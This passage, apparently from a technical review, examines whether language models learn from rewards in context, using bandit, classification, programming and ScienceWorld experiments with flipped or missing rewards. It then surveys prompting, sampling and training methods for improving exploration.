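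The test works very well in a bandit. In the hard instance, the best of five arms pays 1 with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. If we report every 1 as 0 and every 0 as 1, the best arm seems to pay 0.4 and the others 0.6. A good learner then settles on an inferior arm and earns 0.4 per round, less than the 0.44 it would earn by picking arms at random. If we remove the rewards, the record is just a list of arm numbers, and no learner can beat chance. Most tasks that people give to language models contain more information that the model can use without the rewards.

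### Learning labels from right and wrong

In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) had models classify thousands of short texts. In Banking77, one of their five datasets, the model reads a bank customer's message and names one of 77 intents, such as "declined transfer". A program then records the message, the guess and a sentence stating whether the guess was right. It never reveals the correct label after a wrong guess.

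The models barely learned in the naive version, which puts the whole record into the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B starts with an accuracy of 6.2 per cent on Banking77, so about 15 of its first 16 guesses are wrong. A wrong guess rules out only one of 77 labels. If all labels are equally likely, that provides about 0.02 bits of information, compared with 6.3 for a right guess. A wrong guess may also do harm, because it pairs a message with the wrong label and models tend to copy what the prompt contains, as small models do in bandits with arms that appear often. Monea and colleagues attribute the failure to the wrong guesses, since the models learned well once these were removed.

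They tested two fixes, both of which keep only the correct guesses. The first puts all of them into the prompt and raises the temperature to 2. The second, called Stochastic, leaves the temperature at 1 and includes each correct guess with a probability of 0.1, drawing a new sample for every message. A prompt that always holds the entire record hardly changes from one message to the next, so the model tends to repeat its mistakes. Drawing a new sample each time provides exploration because the guesses vary with the evidence in the prompt. It also keeps the prompt short and makes learning more stable. With Stochastic, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.2 per cent on Banking77.

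Discarding wrong guesses is similar to how REINFORCE, a classic algorithm, treats actions with a reward of 0. REINFORCE changes the weights in proportion to $r\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$, so these actions leave the weights unchanged.

In another experiment, Monea and colleagues replaced the label names with meaningless ones such as "label 1043". A customer's message contains no clue to such a name, so this version is close to a true bandit. A model that guesses at random among 77 labels is right about 130 times in 10,000 messages, and it has to learn from those few correct guesses. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B did so starting with no examples in the prompt, but they did not learn without rewards. Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B struggled unless the prompt began with one correct example per label.

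The improvement clearly depends on the reward, but the reward may not need to be in the prompt. In both successful methods, every entry in the prompt carries the same verdict, so the verdicts can't help the model tell good entries from bad. A program has already used the rewards to select the entries, leaving what amounts to a list of correctly labelled examples. The runs without rewards don't show whether the verdicts matter, because they put all guesses into the prompt and so remove the selection as well as the verdicts. A run with only right guesses and no verdicts would have separated the effect of the selection from that of the verdicts.

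Monea and colleagues also inverted the verdicts. This test is uninformative for the naive version, which fails even when all guesses have true verdicts. The Stochastic version does learn to some extent from a record of both right and wrong guesses with true verdicts, and the paper reports only negligible gains when the verdicts are inverted. In the appendix, however, accuracy on CLINC150, a dataset with 150 labels, still rose from 24.6 to 44.8 per cent with inverted verdicts. The guesses probably help even when their verdicts are false, because they show the model which labels exist and what kinds of message might go with them.

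### Puzzles, stories and science experiments

*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader case for reward. The prompt includes every earlier attempt, good or bad, each with a number labelled "Reward" and no verbal feedback. In one version, instructions to try something completely different alternate with instructions to get a higher reward. In the other, the model chooses which of the two to follow.

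In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to get 24. GPT-4.1 attempted the puzzles and, in a separate prompt, scored each step from 0 to 3 based on whether 24 still seemed reachable. One attempt at 4, 9, 10 and 13 began with 9 + 10 = 19 and 19 − 13 = 6, which each scored 3, and ended with 6 + 4 = 10, which scored 0. The scores show that the mistake was in the last step, where multiplying 6 by 4 would have given 24.

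ScienceWorld is a text-based simulation in which an agent carries out simple experiments, such as changing the state of water. It awards points for completed subgoals, up to a maximum of 100. Song and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini there to compare their method with three others. Best-of-N makes independent attempts and keeps the best, Self-Refine has the model criticise its own answers in words, and Reflexion has it write a reflection on each scored attempt.

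| Method | Game of 24: solved within 50 attempts | ScienceWorld: best score so far, averaged over tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 49% | 75 |
| Self-Refine | 47% | 83 |
| Reflexion | 44% | 74 |
| Rewards, alternating instructions | 90% | 88 |
| Rewards, model chooses | 84% | 87 |

The method also did well in creative writing, where GPT-4.1 wrote stories around four given sentences and graded them for coherence. An automated judge preferred these stories to Reflexion's 59 per cent of the time and to Self-Refine's 86 per cent. On problems from two mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT, the method beat Reflexion and Self-Refine with almost every open model tested.

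Performance fell when Song and colleagues set all rewards to 0, and also when they kept only the last three attempts in the context. A version that asked for a different answer each time and showed no rewards did much worse than the full method, so variety alone does not explain the gains. However, a reward of 0 differs from no reward because it marks every attempt as a failure, including the good ones, and may push the model away from them. Song and colleagues never flipped the rewards, which would have tested whether a model follows them when they are wrong.

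In two of the tasks, GPT-4.1 also graded its own answers, so the rewards could only add information that the same model could work out in a separate prompt. Self-grading is a useful way to improve answers, but it makes those tasks weak evidence of learning from the environment.

Another experiment avoids this weakness. GPT-4.1 mini received the titles of 30 research papers published after its training data ended and had to reproduce their abstracts. The reward was ROUGE-recall, roughly the share of the real abstract's wording that also occurs in the model's version. The best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44, Self-Refine 0.45 and Reflexion 0.46. With the scores of earlier attempts in the prompt, the model kept improving for 200 rounds and reached 0.59. Apart from the title, the score was the only outside information about the real abstract. But recall does not penalise extra words,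 so part of the gain could come from abstracts that grew longer and covered more standard phrases. The comparison does not include a run with random scores, which would show how much of the gain depended on the reward.

Song and colleagues also gave stories stored for Qwen3-32B random rewards of 1 or 10 and measured how much each of 2,048 attention heads attended to each story. Attention was significantly correlated with the reward in 597 heads, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Of the 597, 249 attended more to stories with high rewards and 348 more to stories with low ones. The model therefore does process the number, but with 500 observations per head, even a correlation of 0.09 is significant, and that accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation. It is also unclear from this measurement whether these heads affect what the model writes.

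### Flipping the rewards

Kwon, Koh and colleagues ran the missing test in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (October 2026), which also appears as *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement*. They used ScienceWorld and two sets of programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where the reward is the share of unit tests that a program passes. Their main model, Qwen-3.5-9B, attempted 40 tasks from each benchmark, with 50 attempts per programming problem and ten per ScienceWorld task.

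Four versions differed only in the reward attached to each stored attempt. The first used the true reward $r$, the second used a random reward, and the third left the reward out. The fourth replaced $r$ with $r_{\max} + r_{\min} - r$, so the best attempt carried the lowest reward. A fifth set of runs had no memory.

With true rewards, the model clearly improved over the runs without memory on every benchmark. With random or missing rewards, it improved about as much. Even with flipped rewards, it stayed well above the runs without memory and ended only slightly lower than with true rewards on the programming problems. The opposite would happen in the bandit.

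The statistical tests do not rule out a benefit from true rewards. On HumanEval+, the final score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.037 higher with true rewards than with missing rewards (95 per cent confidence interval −0.056 to 0.130). On MBPP+, it was 0.028 higher with true rewards than with random rewards (−0.042 to 0.098). Neither difference is significant, but both intervals include an advantage of 9 percentage points. The published tests do not cover flipped rewards, which should have the largest effect.

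When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numerical rewards in ScienceWorld with four verbal grades, from "failure" to "success", flipping the rewards did make the model perform worse. So the model's insensitivity to flipped numbers seems to come at least partly from how the prompt presents the reward.

### Fourteen pairs out of 360

When memory builds up over a run, false rewards can also change which attempts the model makes and therefore what it stores. To rule this out, Kwon and colleagues drew five attempts per problem in advance and used the same five in every version. They tested six models on 30 problems from each programming benchmark, giving 360 problem-model pairs.

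In 213 pairs, the model did no better with stored attempts and their true rewards than without memory. In 133, it improved with true rewards but did at least as well with random or flipped ones. In just 14 pairs, the model improved and did better with true rewards than with either random or flipped ones.

The last figure is hard to interpret because of how the pairs were counted. If rewards had no effect and no two scores were equal, the version with true rewards would still score highest of the three at least a third of the time, which would put at least 49 of the 147 improved pairs in the reward-sensitive group. Only 14 pairs are in that group, so ties must be common, unless true rewards did harm. Ties are likely wherever a model passes all the tests in every version. Such a problem counts as evidence against the reward, although it couldn't have revealed an effect.

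The individual scores are also noisy. Each one averages 15 programs, five for each of three random seeds. If each program has even odds of passing all its tests or none, chance alone typically moves the average by 13 percentage points. The smallest models add little evidence, since Qwen-3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B improved on only three to seven problems out of 30 on each benchmark. When Kwon and colleagues applied the same categories to the runs with growing memory, half of the improvements on MBPP+ were reward-sensitive, which again could be due to chance.

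### Copying stored programs

A more direct measurement asks how much a stored program raises the probability that the model writes the same program again. Let $q$ be the problem, $m$ the instructions and $\mathcal{M}$ a memory of ten earlier programs. The leave-one-out measure for a program $\tau^*$ in the memory is

$$\Delta(\tau^*) = \log \pi(\tau^* \mid q, m, \mathcal{M}) - \log \pi(\tau^* \mid q, m, \mathcal{M} \setminus \{\tau^*\}).$$

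The researchers compute the program's log-probability with the full memory, then again with the program removed from the memory, and subtract the second value from the first. They average the difference over tokens, so a value of 0.416 means the program's presence in memory makes each token about 1.5 times as probable on average. A program of 100 tokens becomes about $10^{18}$ times as probable.

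The figure of 0.416 is the effect of the lowest-scoring program when the memory shows no rewards. Adding its true, low reward reduced the effect to 0.360, and adding a false, high reward increased it to 0.474, so the model responds to rewards in the right direction. Kwon and colleagues take the larger of these two changes, 0.058, and conclude that the reward matters about 14 per cent as much as the presence of the program. The difference between a true and a false reward is about twice as large, at 0.114, but this is still only 27 per cent of the effect of the program's presence.

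They also had the model write 500 programs per condition and counted exact matches, ignoring differences in layout.

| Memory | Copies of the best program | Copies of the worst program | Copies of any stored program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 0.7% | 16.3% |
| Programs without rewards | 1.8% | 3.1% | 34.3% |
| True rewards | 3.0% | 2.5% | 30.5% |
| All rewards flipped | 1.1% | 3.1% | 29–30% |
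| All rewards set to 0 | 1.7% | 2.3% | 27–28% |
| True rewards, short reasoning first | 5.7% | 1.3% | 28–29% |

The first row gives the rate at which the model happens to write one of the stored programs without seeing them. Showing the model these programs more than doubled the rate, to 34.3 per cent, and no reward brought it close to its original level. Telling the model not to imitate failures and to try something different left the rate at 30 per cent. Position in the memory mattered more than any change in reward. When the best program came last, the model copied it 13.2 per cent of the time.

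The results in the first two columns are more mixed. With true rewards, the model copied the best program nearly three times as often as with flipped rewards. With flipped rewards, it copied the best program no more often than it did without any memory. When the model reasoned briefly before answering, it copied the best program more than four times as often as the worst. Reasoning may help the model use the scores, or it may help it judge the programs for itself. All these rates are low, and the main text and appendix give different values for some of them, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

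Copying alone can't explain why the models improved. If a model samples ten programs and then copies one of them at random, its expected score is the same as for a fresh attempt. To do better, it has to favour the good programs or write something better than any of them. Because it improves without rewards, it must get the information to do this from the programs themselves. It may recognise faults in the code, or it may follow what most of the programs have in common, which helps if correct parts recur more often than any particular mistake.

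Another experiment also found that models tend to copy their failures. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on tool calls and program repair. The models were more likely to write a failed action again once the action and its error message were in the record. Among four candidate actions, its probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, the failed action alone still produced 83 per cent of the full effect. The error message had little influence, and the direction of that influence differed between the two tasks. Larger models may copy less, but the result is a reason for caution with any agent that stores its own failures.

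### Shuffled attempts

Kwon and colleagues also damaged the stored attempts to find out what makes them useful. They reordered the middle parts, mixed segments from different attempts, or inserted a random token that broke the code. For comparison, they used attempts at a different task and random valid actions. The table gives the average score with ten stored attempts. ScienceWorld results can be negative because a serious error lowers the score by up to 100 points.

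| Stored attempts | MBPP+ | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts at the same task | 0.250 | −32.5 |
| Attempts from an earlier run with memory | 0.245 | −42.2 |
| The same, reordered | 0.243 | −38.6 |
| The same, mixed | 0.251 | −39.7 |
| The same, with a random token | 0.242 | not tested |
| Attempts at a different task | 0.122 | −43.0 |
| Random valid actions or code | 0.102 | −68.2 |

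Damaged attempts worked as well as intact ones. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model relies on an attempt's surface form and relevance to the task rather than on whether its content is correct. They compare this with supervised in-context learning, where earlier research found that examples with random labels can work almost as well as correctly labeled ones.

The programming result is real but allows a different interpretation. The test destroys the order of a program's content but leaves much of the content in place. A shuffled program still contains the right function name, most of the right formulas and the right special cases. In the published example of mixing, both parents are correct programs for the same problem. The mixed program doesn't run, but a model that knows the language could repair it.

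The ScienceWorld column supports much less. The agent scored −42.2 with intact attempts at the right task in memory and −43.0 with attempts at a different task, a difference well within the spread between samples. If the intact history was no more useful than an unrelated one, it is unsurprising that shuffling it did no harm. The table also lacks a run without memory, so it can't show whether any of these memories helped.

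### How far the false-reward test reaches

A false reward can hurt performance only if the model needs the reward. If someone marks a correct program as a failure, the model can partly check that mark against the program, and a competent programmer given the same record might also ignore it. In a bandit, the model has nothing to check the reward against, so the earlier bandit results already show that language models can learn from rewards in context. Reasoning models had about as little regret as UCB over 300 rounds, which is impossible for a player that ignores the payouts.

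Improving despite false rewards does not distinguish learning in context from ordinary reinforcement learning, because models can also do this when training changes their weights. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers in the training set with the model's own most frequent wrong answers. Qwen models generalised to new problems even when almost all the answers were wrong, while Llama models learned to earn the false rewards and generalised worse. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that training with random rewards can also improve a model, and that two versions of the same model learned different amounts from identical attempts and rewards. The training algorithm was still reinforcement learning, even though the reward was not the source of those improvements.

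The choice of models limits the conclusion further. Kwon and colleagues measured the improvement curves on Qwen-3.5-9B, with a repeat on Llama 3.1 8B in ScienceWorld, and used only small or mid-sized models in their other tests. They note that larger models may use the labels in their examples differently. Song and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-4.1 and gave rewards for single steps in two of their tasks. Either difference might explain why missing rewards hurt performance in one study but not in the other.

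When small and mid-sized models retry programming problems with their raw attempts in the prompt, most of the improvement does not depend on correct rewards. Improvement on such tasks is therefore evidence of learning from reward only if the model does not improve when the rewards are false. In-context improvement is still sometimes reinforcement learning, as in bandits and probably in tasks such as the hidden abstracts, where the score gives the model information it can't get by reading its own attempts.

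Rewards had a more dependable effect when a program used them to choose what the model saw. Classification worked once the wrong guesses were removed, and in another test by Kwon and colleagues, a memory of the highest-scoring programs led to better results than a memory of the lowest-scoring ones.

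## Can prompting, training or outside algorithms repair exploration?

Outside code, changes in how answers are sampled, and further training have all made language models explore better in bandits. These methods differ widely in how much of the exploring they leave to the model. With the most help, a program computes everything a bandit algorithm needs and the model only has to read off the answer. With the least, the model uses reward over several attempts to learn when gathering information is worthwhile.

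### When code does the counting

The one prompt that got GPT-4 to explore well relied on a summary of each arm's pulls and average reward. In *EVOLVE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) also had a program compute the two parts of each arm's UCB score, its average reward and its exploration bonus. The prompt lists both before each choice, so the model only has to add them and pick the arm with the largest sum.

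Nie and colleagues tested this on 16 kinds of bandit with 5 or 20 arms, and on a contextual bandit in which the model recommends one of 10 or 30 films to a user. They compared set-ups by win rate, the share of a set-up's comparisons with the others in which it collected significantly more reward. A set-up's win rate depends on which others it is compared with. Win rates rank the set-ups but don't show how much reward each one loses.

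| In the prompt | Gemini 1.5 Flash, bandits | Gemini 1.5 Pro, bandits | Gemini 1.5 Flash, films | Gemini 1.5 Pro, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | 27.7% | 45.5% | 0.0% | 7.1% |
| Summary of each arm | 34.8% | 60.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Computed UCB values | 32.2% | 59.6% | 46.4% | 64.3% |

UCB itself won 90.6 per cent of its comparisons in the bandits, and LinUCB won 96.4 per cent with the films.

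In the ordinary bandits, the computed UCB values were no better than the plain summary. Over 1,000 rounds with rewards of 0 or 1, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the best arm 23.9 per cent of the time with the UCB values and 23.5 per cent with the summary, while UCB itself chose it 65.0 per cent of the time. The prompt contained the estimated reward and exploration bonus for every arm, so neither misreading the history nor estimating uncertainty poorly can explain this gap. The model did not combine the two numbers as UCB does, perhaps partly because the prompt, judging by the published example, contained no instruction to add them. Two much smaller models, Gemma 2B and 9B, won less than 5 per cent of their comparisons with the UCB values, fewer than with the raw history.

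The values helped far more with the films, where computing them requires a regression on the users' features. But if the model follows the values, the program has done all the exploring, and if it departs from them, it usually does worse than the program alone. Computed UCB values are therefore useful for finding which step a model gets wrong, but they are hard to justify as a remedy when the same program could pick the arm, whereas a plain summary leaves that decision to the model.

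### Choosing among candidate actions

*DORA Explorer* changes how a program selects the model's action and leaves the weights alone. Raising the temperature makes individual tokens more random, but two different wordings can amount to the same action, and a very random sentence may not be a valid action at all. So *DORA Explorer* has the model list up to 20 candidate actions in one go, discards those it has already tried in the same situation, and scores the rest:

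$$s(a) = 0.8\,\tilde\mu(a) - 0.2\,\tilde\sigma^2(a), \qquad P(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda s(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\lambda s(a')}}.$$

Here $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the log-probabilities that the model gives to the action's tokens, rescaled across the candidates to lie between 0 and 1. A program then draws an action with probability $P(a)$. When $\lambda$ is near 0, all candidates are about equally likely, and when it is large, the top candidate is nearly always drawn.

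In bandits, $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 40 on a schedule fixed in advance, slowly at first. After a quarter of the run, $\lambda$ is still about 0.7, so the best-scoring candidate is at most twice as likely as the worst. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on the hard instance over 500 rounds, with 20 runs for each version of the model and 1,000 for the standard algorithms.

| Player | Suffix failures | Rounds on the best arm | Regret |
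|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, temperature 0 | 90% | 10% | 90.0 |
| Llama, temperature 1 | 85% | 13% | 86.9 |
| Llama, temperature 1.5 | 0% | 68% | 34.6 |
| Llama with DORA | 0% | 70% | 28.7 |
| Thompson sampling | 0% | 74% | 25.7 |
| UCB | 1% | 82% | 17.6 |

Raising the temperature alone achieved most of the improvement here. In 200-round runs, the candidate method had a clearer advantage, with a regret of 15.3 compared with 28.5 at temperature 1.5. A quarter of the runs at temperature 1.5 still had suffix failures.

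In these bandits, most of the exploration comes from the schedule. The schedule requires knowing the length of the run, and it would keep trying bad arms for just as long even if the best one were obvious after ten pulls. The prompt also contains a summary of each arm, so code handles both the counting and the timing, and the model ranks the arms.

In text adventures, where nobody knows in advance when exploring will help, the model decides at each step whether to explore and how large $\lambda$ should be. With this method, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 45.4 per cent of the available points on TextWorld, a set of cooking games. The best ordinary prompt, ReAct, which has the model write a thought before each action, scored 31.4. Choosing at random among the same kind of candidates scored 15.3, so the ranking matters and variety alone does harm. Llama 3.1 8B repeated an action in the same situation 185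 times with this method, compared with more than 600 times under every other prompt.

The gains are uneven. In AlfWorld, a set of household tasks, three of the four models scored 2.78 per cent, equivalent to one success in 36 attempts. In Jericho, a collection of long text adventures written by people, every model did better with at least one other prompt. The method also needs token probabilities, which most commercial models do not provide.

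### Posterior sampling in plain language

In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) keep the structure of posterior sampling but replace each step with a call to a language model. None of the prompts includes an instruction to explore. One call maintains a written description of what the agent knows about the task and how uncertain it is, and revises it after each episode based on what happened. Another reads this description and makes up one plausible version of the task, and a third acts for an episode as if that version were true.

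On the hard bandit instance, the initial description gives each arm a Beta(1, 1) distribution in words. GPT-4o kept the counts correctly and had little trouble choosing the best arm under a given draw, but it made the draws poorly. At temperatures up to 1, the sampled values in many runs favoured whichever arm had the most successes, and the agent behaved much like the greedy rule.

Thompson sampling returns to an arm whose early rewards were unluckily low because some of its draws land well above the arm's estimated mean. If a model supplies the draws and always answers with something close to that mean, it never produces such a high draw. The algorithm then loses the randomness that makes it explore, even though it is still nominally posterior sampling.

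Raising the temperature of the sampling step to 1.2 brought the agent's behaviour closer to Thompson sampling. The agent had lower regret over 100 rounds than Thompson sampling itself, but 20 runs are too few to show that it is better, and Arumugam and Griffiths don't claim that it is. A temperature found by trial on one bandit also may not give the draws the right spread on another.

The method is more interesting in tasks that ordinary posterior sampling can't handle. In one, the agent has eight attempts to find a code of three different digits and learns after each digit whether it is right, misplaced or absent. In another, it plays Wordle, with six attempts to find a five-letter word from similar clues. The agent needs only a description of which codes or words are still possible, not a statistical model of the whole game. In both tasks, it had lower regret than Reflexion and the method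 of Monea and colleagues. In Wordle, switching from GPT-4o to DeepSeek-R1 helped every agent, but the best rival with DeepSeek-R1 was not significantly better than posterior sampling with GPT-4o.

Posterior sampling does worse, however, when its starting description is wrong. In a customer-service task, GPT-4o listed the possible causes of a customer's problem and sometimes left out the true one. Posterior sampling cannot find a cause that its starting description rules out. When the researchers made sure that the list included the true cause, without indicating which one it was, posterior sampling clearly beat the other methods.

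Randomness in the environment also caused difficulty. In RiverSwim, the agent can drift downstream for a reward of 0.005 or swim upstream for a reward of 1, but each upstream stroke succeeds only 35 per cent of the time. GPT-4o could not keep its description up to date even when the river had only three positions. With o1-mini, regret was about as low as with standard posterior sampling, while a Reflexion agent stopped trying to swim upstream and settled for the small reward. On a longer river, o1-mini's planning failed too. In all these tasks, the algorithm supplies the exploration strategy, but its success is limited by how well the model keeps records, samples and plans.

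### Copying UCB

A model can also learn a bandit algorithm from examples and then run without help. The simplest way is to put the examples in the prompt. When Nie and colleagues showed Gemini 1.5 Flash five complete UCB runs with summarised histories, its win rate on the bandit tasks rose to 50.2 per cent. The same kind of examples lowered the win rate of the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro from 60.0 to 56.4 per cent on the bandit tasks and from 64.3 to 25.0 per cent on the film tasks. Nie and colleagues suspect that hand-made examples disrupt the larger model's own reasoning.

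Fine-tuning worked better. It amounts to algorithm distillation with a language model in place of a small transformer, UCB as the source algorithm and histories written as text. Each bandit training set contained 50 runs from one kind of bandit. Nie and colleagues report fine-tuning results only for Gemini 1.5 Flash. With raw histories, its win rate in the bandits rose from 27.7 to 65.6 per cent, above the best result for the untrained Gemini 1.5 Pro but far below UCB's 90.6. On the film task it reached 89.3 per cent, close to LinUCB, but only when both the training runs and the test prompts included the computed values; with raw histories its win rate was 28.6 per cent.

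Fine-tuning with the computed values did not help in the ordinary bandits, where the win rate was 28.3, slightly below the untrained model's. This is strange, because the correct answer in that training set was always the arm with the largest sum, which should have been the easiest rule to learn. The paper does not explain the result.

To compare regret, they fitted each set-up's curve with

$$f(T) = \frac{\lambda_1 (\log T)^{\alpha}}{\Delta_{\min}} + \beta T + \lambda_2,$$

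where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the gap between the two best arms and $\alpha$ is a fitted exponent. A positive $\beta$ means that regret keeps growing linearly. The fine-tuned Flash model had a $\beta$ of about zero, Gemini 1.5 Pro with a summary or UCB values came close, and the Gemma models stayed linear with almost every method.

When $\alpha$ is around 5.7, the first term in these fits grows about tenfold between round 100 and round 1,000, as a linear term would. A $\beta$ of zero is therefore good evidence of efficient exploration only if $\alpha$ is also small, and fits to runs of at most 1,000 rounds cannot show what happens later.

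### Reward over 50 rounds

Schmied and colleagues raised the number of arms that Gemma 2 tried by training it with reinforcement learning. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, looked at what such training does to exploration over longer runs. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on five-armed bandits of 50 rounds, with a summary of each arm in the prompt and reasoning before each choice. The models learned from one of four signals:

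- worked examples of the UCB calculation, which the model learned to imitate;
- the reward the chosen arm actually returned;
- the chosen arm's true mean, rescaled so that the worst arm gives 0 and the best gives 1;
- a reward of 1 whenever the model's choice matched UCB's.

Using an arm's true mean reward removes sampling noise from the training signal, which makes learning easier. The true mean is available only in training, where the experimenters know each arm's reward distribution.

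The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model over 64 test runs of 300 rounds, on bandits with Gaussian rewards like those in training. The last column counts suffix failures from round 150 on.

| Player | Average reward, first 50 rounds | Average reward, 300 rounds | Greedy choices | Suffix failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.91 | 1.01 | 98.3% | 16 of 64 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.77 | 1.00 | 85.2% | 0 of 64 |
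| UCB | 0.91 | 1.04 | 95.4% | 3 of 64 |
| Qwen, untrained | 0.55 | 0.79 | 65.4% | 0 of 64 |
| Qwen, UCB examples | 0.92 | 1.05 | 95.5% | 4 of 64 |
| Qwen, actual reward | 0.81 | 1.01 | 91.7% | 3 of 64 |
| Qwen, true mean | 0.84 | 1.01 | 95.8% | 4 of 64 |
| Qwen, matching UCB | 0.92 | 1.05 | 97.0% | 6 of 64 |

Training greatly increased reward in every version. The untrained model spread its choices too widely, though it never abandoned the best arm. The trained models usually settled on the best arm but sometimes stopped choosing it altogether. A trained model's six such failures, against none for the untrained model, would arise by chance only about 3% of the time if the two were equally likely to fail. The difference between six failures and UCB's three could easily be due to chance.

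The short training horizon helps to explain the greedy tendency. Greedy and UCB earned exactly the same average reward over the first 50 rounds and differed only later, so training on runs of this length does not favor UCB.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose an arm that has done badly so far has a 5 per cent chance of being better than the current favourite by 0.2 per round, and is otherwise worse by 0.2. Suppose also that ten more pulls would settle the question. With $R$ rounds left after the test, the expected gain from testing is

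$$0.05 \times 0.2 \times (10 + R) - 0.95 \times 0.2 \times 10 = 0.01R - 1.8.$$

The test is worthwhile only if more than 180 rounds remain. In a 50-round run it always reduces the total reward, so a model trained on such runs learns not to test the arm. In a 300-round run the test would be worthwhile early on. During training, Chen and colleagues do include an estimated value for a 51st round to represent later rewards, but the model that makes this estimate was also trained only on 50-round runs.

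The model rewarded for matching UCB has a different incentive, because it receives its reward immediately after each choice. But UCB makes a greedy choice in 83 per cent of the first 50 rounds, so a model that learns always to pick the best-looking arm would collect most of the reward. Only a small part of the training signal therefore concerns exploration. The teacher was also rather greedy for a UCB rule, with a bonus of $0.5\sqrt{\log t / n}$, about a third of the size in Slivkins's version.

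The model's written reasoning shows what it learned instead. In 98 per cent of cases it used a formula close to

$$\bar\mu(a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\log(n(a)+1)}{n(a)}}.$$

In UCB the logarithm contains the total number of rounds, so a neglected arm's bonus keeps growing until the arm is pulled again. Here the logarithm depends only on the number of times the arm itself has been pulled. With $C = 0.5$, an arm pulled once keeps a bonus of 0.42 however many rounds pass, whereas under the teacher's rule the bonus would be 0.99 at round 50 and 1.19 at round 300. When trained on rewards of 0 or 1, the model produced $C/\sqrt{n(a)}$, which has the same flaw. Banihashem and colleagues proved that confidence intervals of constant width lead to linear regret, and this formula produces such intervals.

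That also explains how a student could get slightly more reward than its teacher, which a perfect copy can't do. The student differed from UCB mostly by being greedier, which increased its average reward over 300 rounds. The 3-billion-parameter model learned with UCB as a teacher but did not improve at all when trained on the true means. Finding a good exploration rule from reward alone seems hard for small models, even in a bandit.

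### Reward over several attempts

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, apply the idea behind RL² to a language model. The agent gets up to three attempts at the same task and stops when it succeeds. After each failure it writes a reflection on what went wrong, and both the attempt and the reflection stay in its context for the next try. Training credits every action with the reward of its own attempt and, at a discount, with that of later ones:

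$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m>n} \gamma^{\,m-n} g_0^{(m)}.$$

Here $g_t^{(n)}$ is the reward from step $t$ to the end of attempt $n$, and $g_0^{(m)}$ is the total reward of a later attempt $m$, both discounted as usual for later steps. With $\gamma = 0$ this is ordinary reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues mostly used $\gamma = 0.6$, which makes a success on the second attempt worth 60 per cent of one on the first.

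Qwen3-4B was trained on MineSweeper, a simulated online shop and Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets. The baseline is the strongest of four ordinary reinforcement-learning methods, trained on the same number of attempts.

| Task | Ordinary training, solved on first attempt | Ordinary training, solved within three | Multi-attempt training, solved on first attempt | Multi-attempt training, solved within three |
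|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Online shop | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

In MineSweeper and the shop, the new training made the first attempt worse and the later ones much better, a trade the objective favours. In MineSweeper, the newly trained agent solved 66.4 per cent of games within two attempts. If a game solved on the first attempt is worth 1 and each further attempt multiplies that value by 0.6, the agent's expected return is $0.441 + 0.6 \times 0.223 + 0.36 \times 0.080 \approx 0.60$, compared with 0.54 for ordinary training. On the first attempt alone, ordinary training does better, with 0.52 against 0.44.

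We would expect a weaker first attempt from an agent that gathers information before it tries to win. But the later gains could also come from better use of the record of earlier attempts, and the results don't separate the two explanations. For example, the whole board is visible in Sokoban, so there is nothing hidden to discover. Success still rose by 13.5 percentage points over three attempts, so the agent must have been correcting its planning mistakes.

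Jiang and colleagues also measured how varied the agent's attempts were. Ordinary training made them much more uniform. Multi-attempt training kept more of the variety, though less than the untrained model had, so "preserves exploration" would describe this result better than "induces exploration". With multi-attempt training, the agent must make its attempts one after another, and training took about twice as long.

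In work on reasoning models, "exploration" can also mean trying several approaches to a problem within a single chain of thought before answering. A length-based incentive proposed in February 2026 aims to promote this kind of exploration by encouraging models to reason for longer. It may well help with a mathematics problem, where the model can check an idea by thinking it through. In a bandit, a longer chain of thought can improve the choice of the next arm, but the model still has to pull an untried arm to learn about its reward. Guiomar and colleagues found that extended reasoning improved inference far more than sampling, so success with one kind of exploration is weak evidence about the other.

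### Tests on new tasks

Remedies without training avoid a mismatch between training and test tasks, but their settings may still not carry over from one task to another. A temperature of 1.5 eliminated suffix failures for Llama 3.1 8B in 500-round bandits but reduced its TextWorld score from 39.4 to 0. With the schedule that worked for *DORA Explorer* in bandits, the same model scored 21.0 in TextWorld, about half its score when the model itself controlled when to explore. Posterior sampling in plain language requires someone to write a new starting description for each kind of task.

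The fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash passed a fairly demanding test of transfer. After training on easy bandits with five arms, it had a win rate of 48.4 per cent on hard ones with 20, compared with 34.0 per cent for the untrained model with a summary. Training on the hardest kind of bandit gave even better results across all 16 kinds. The film results are weaker evidence of transfer because only the users were new, while the films and the way the simulator computed ratings were the same as in training.

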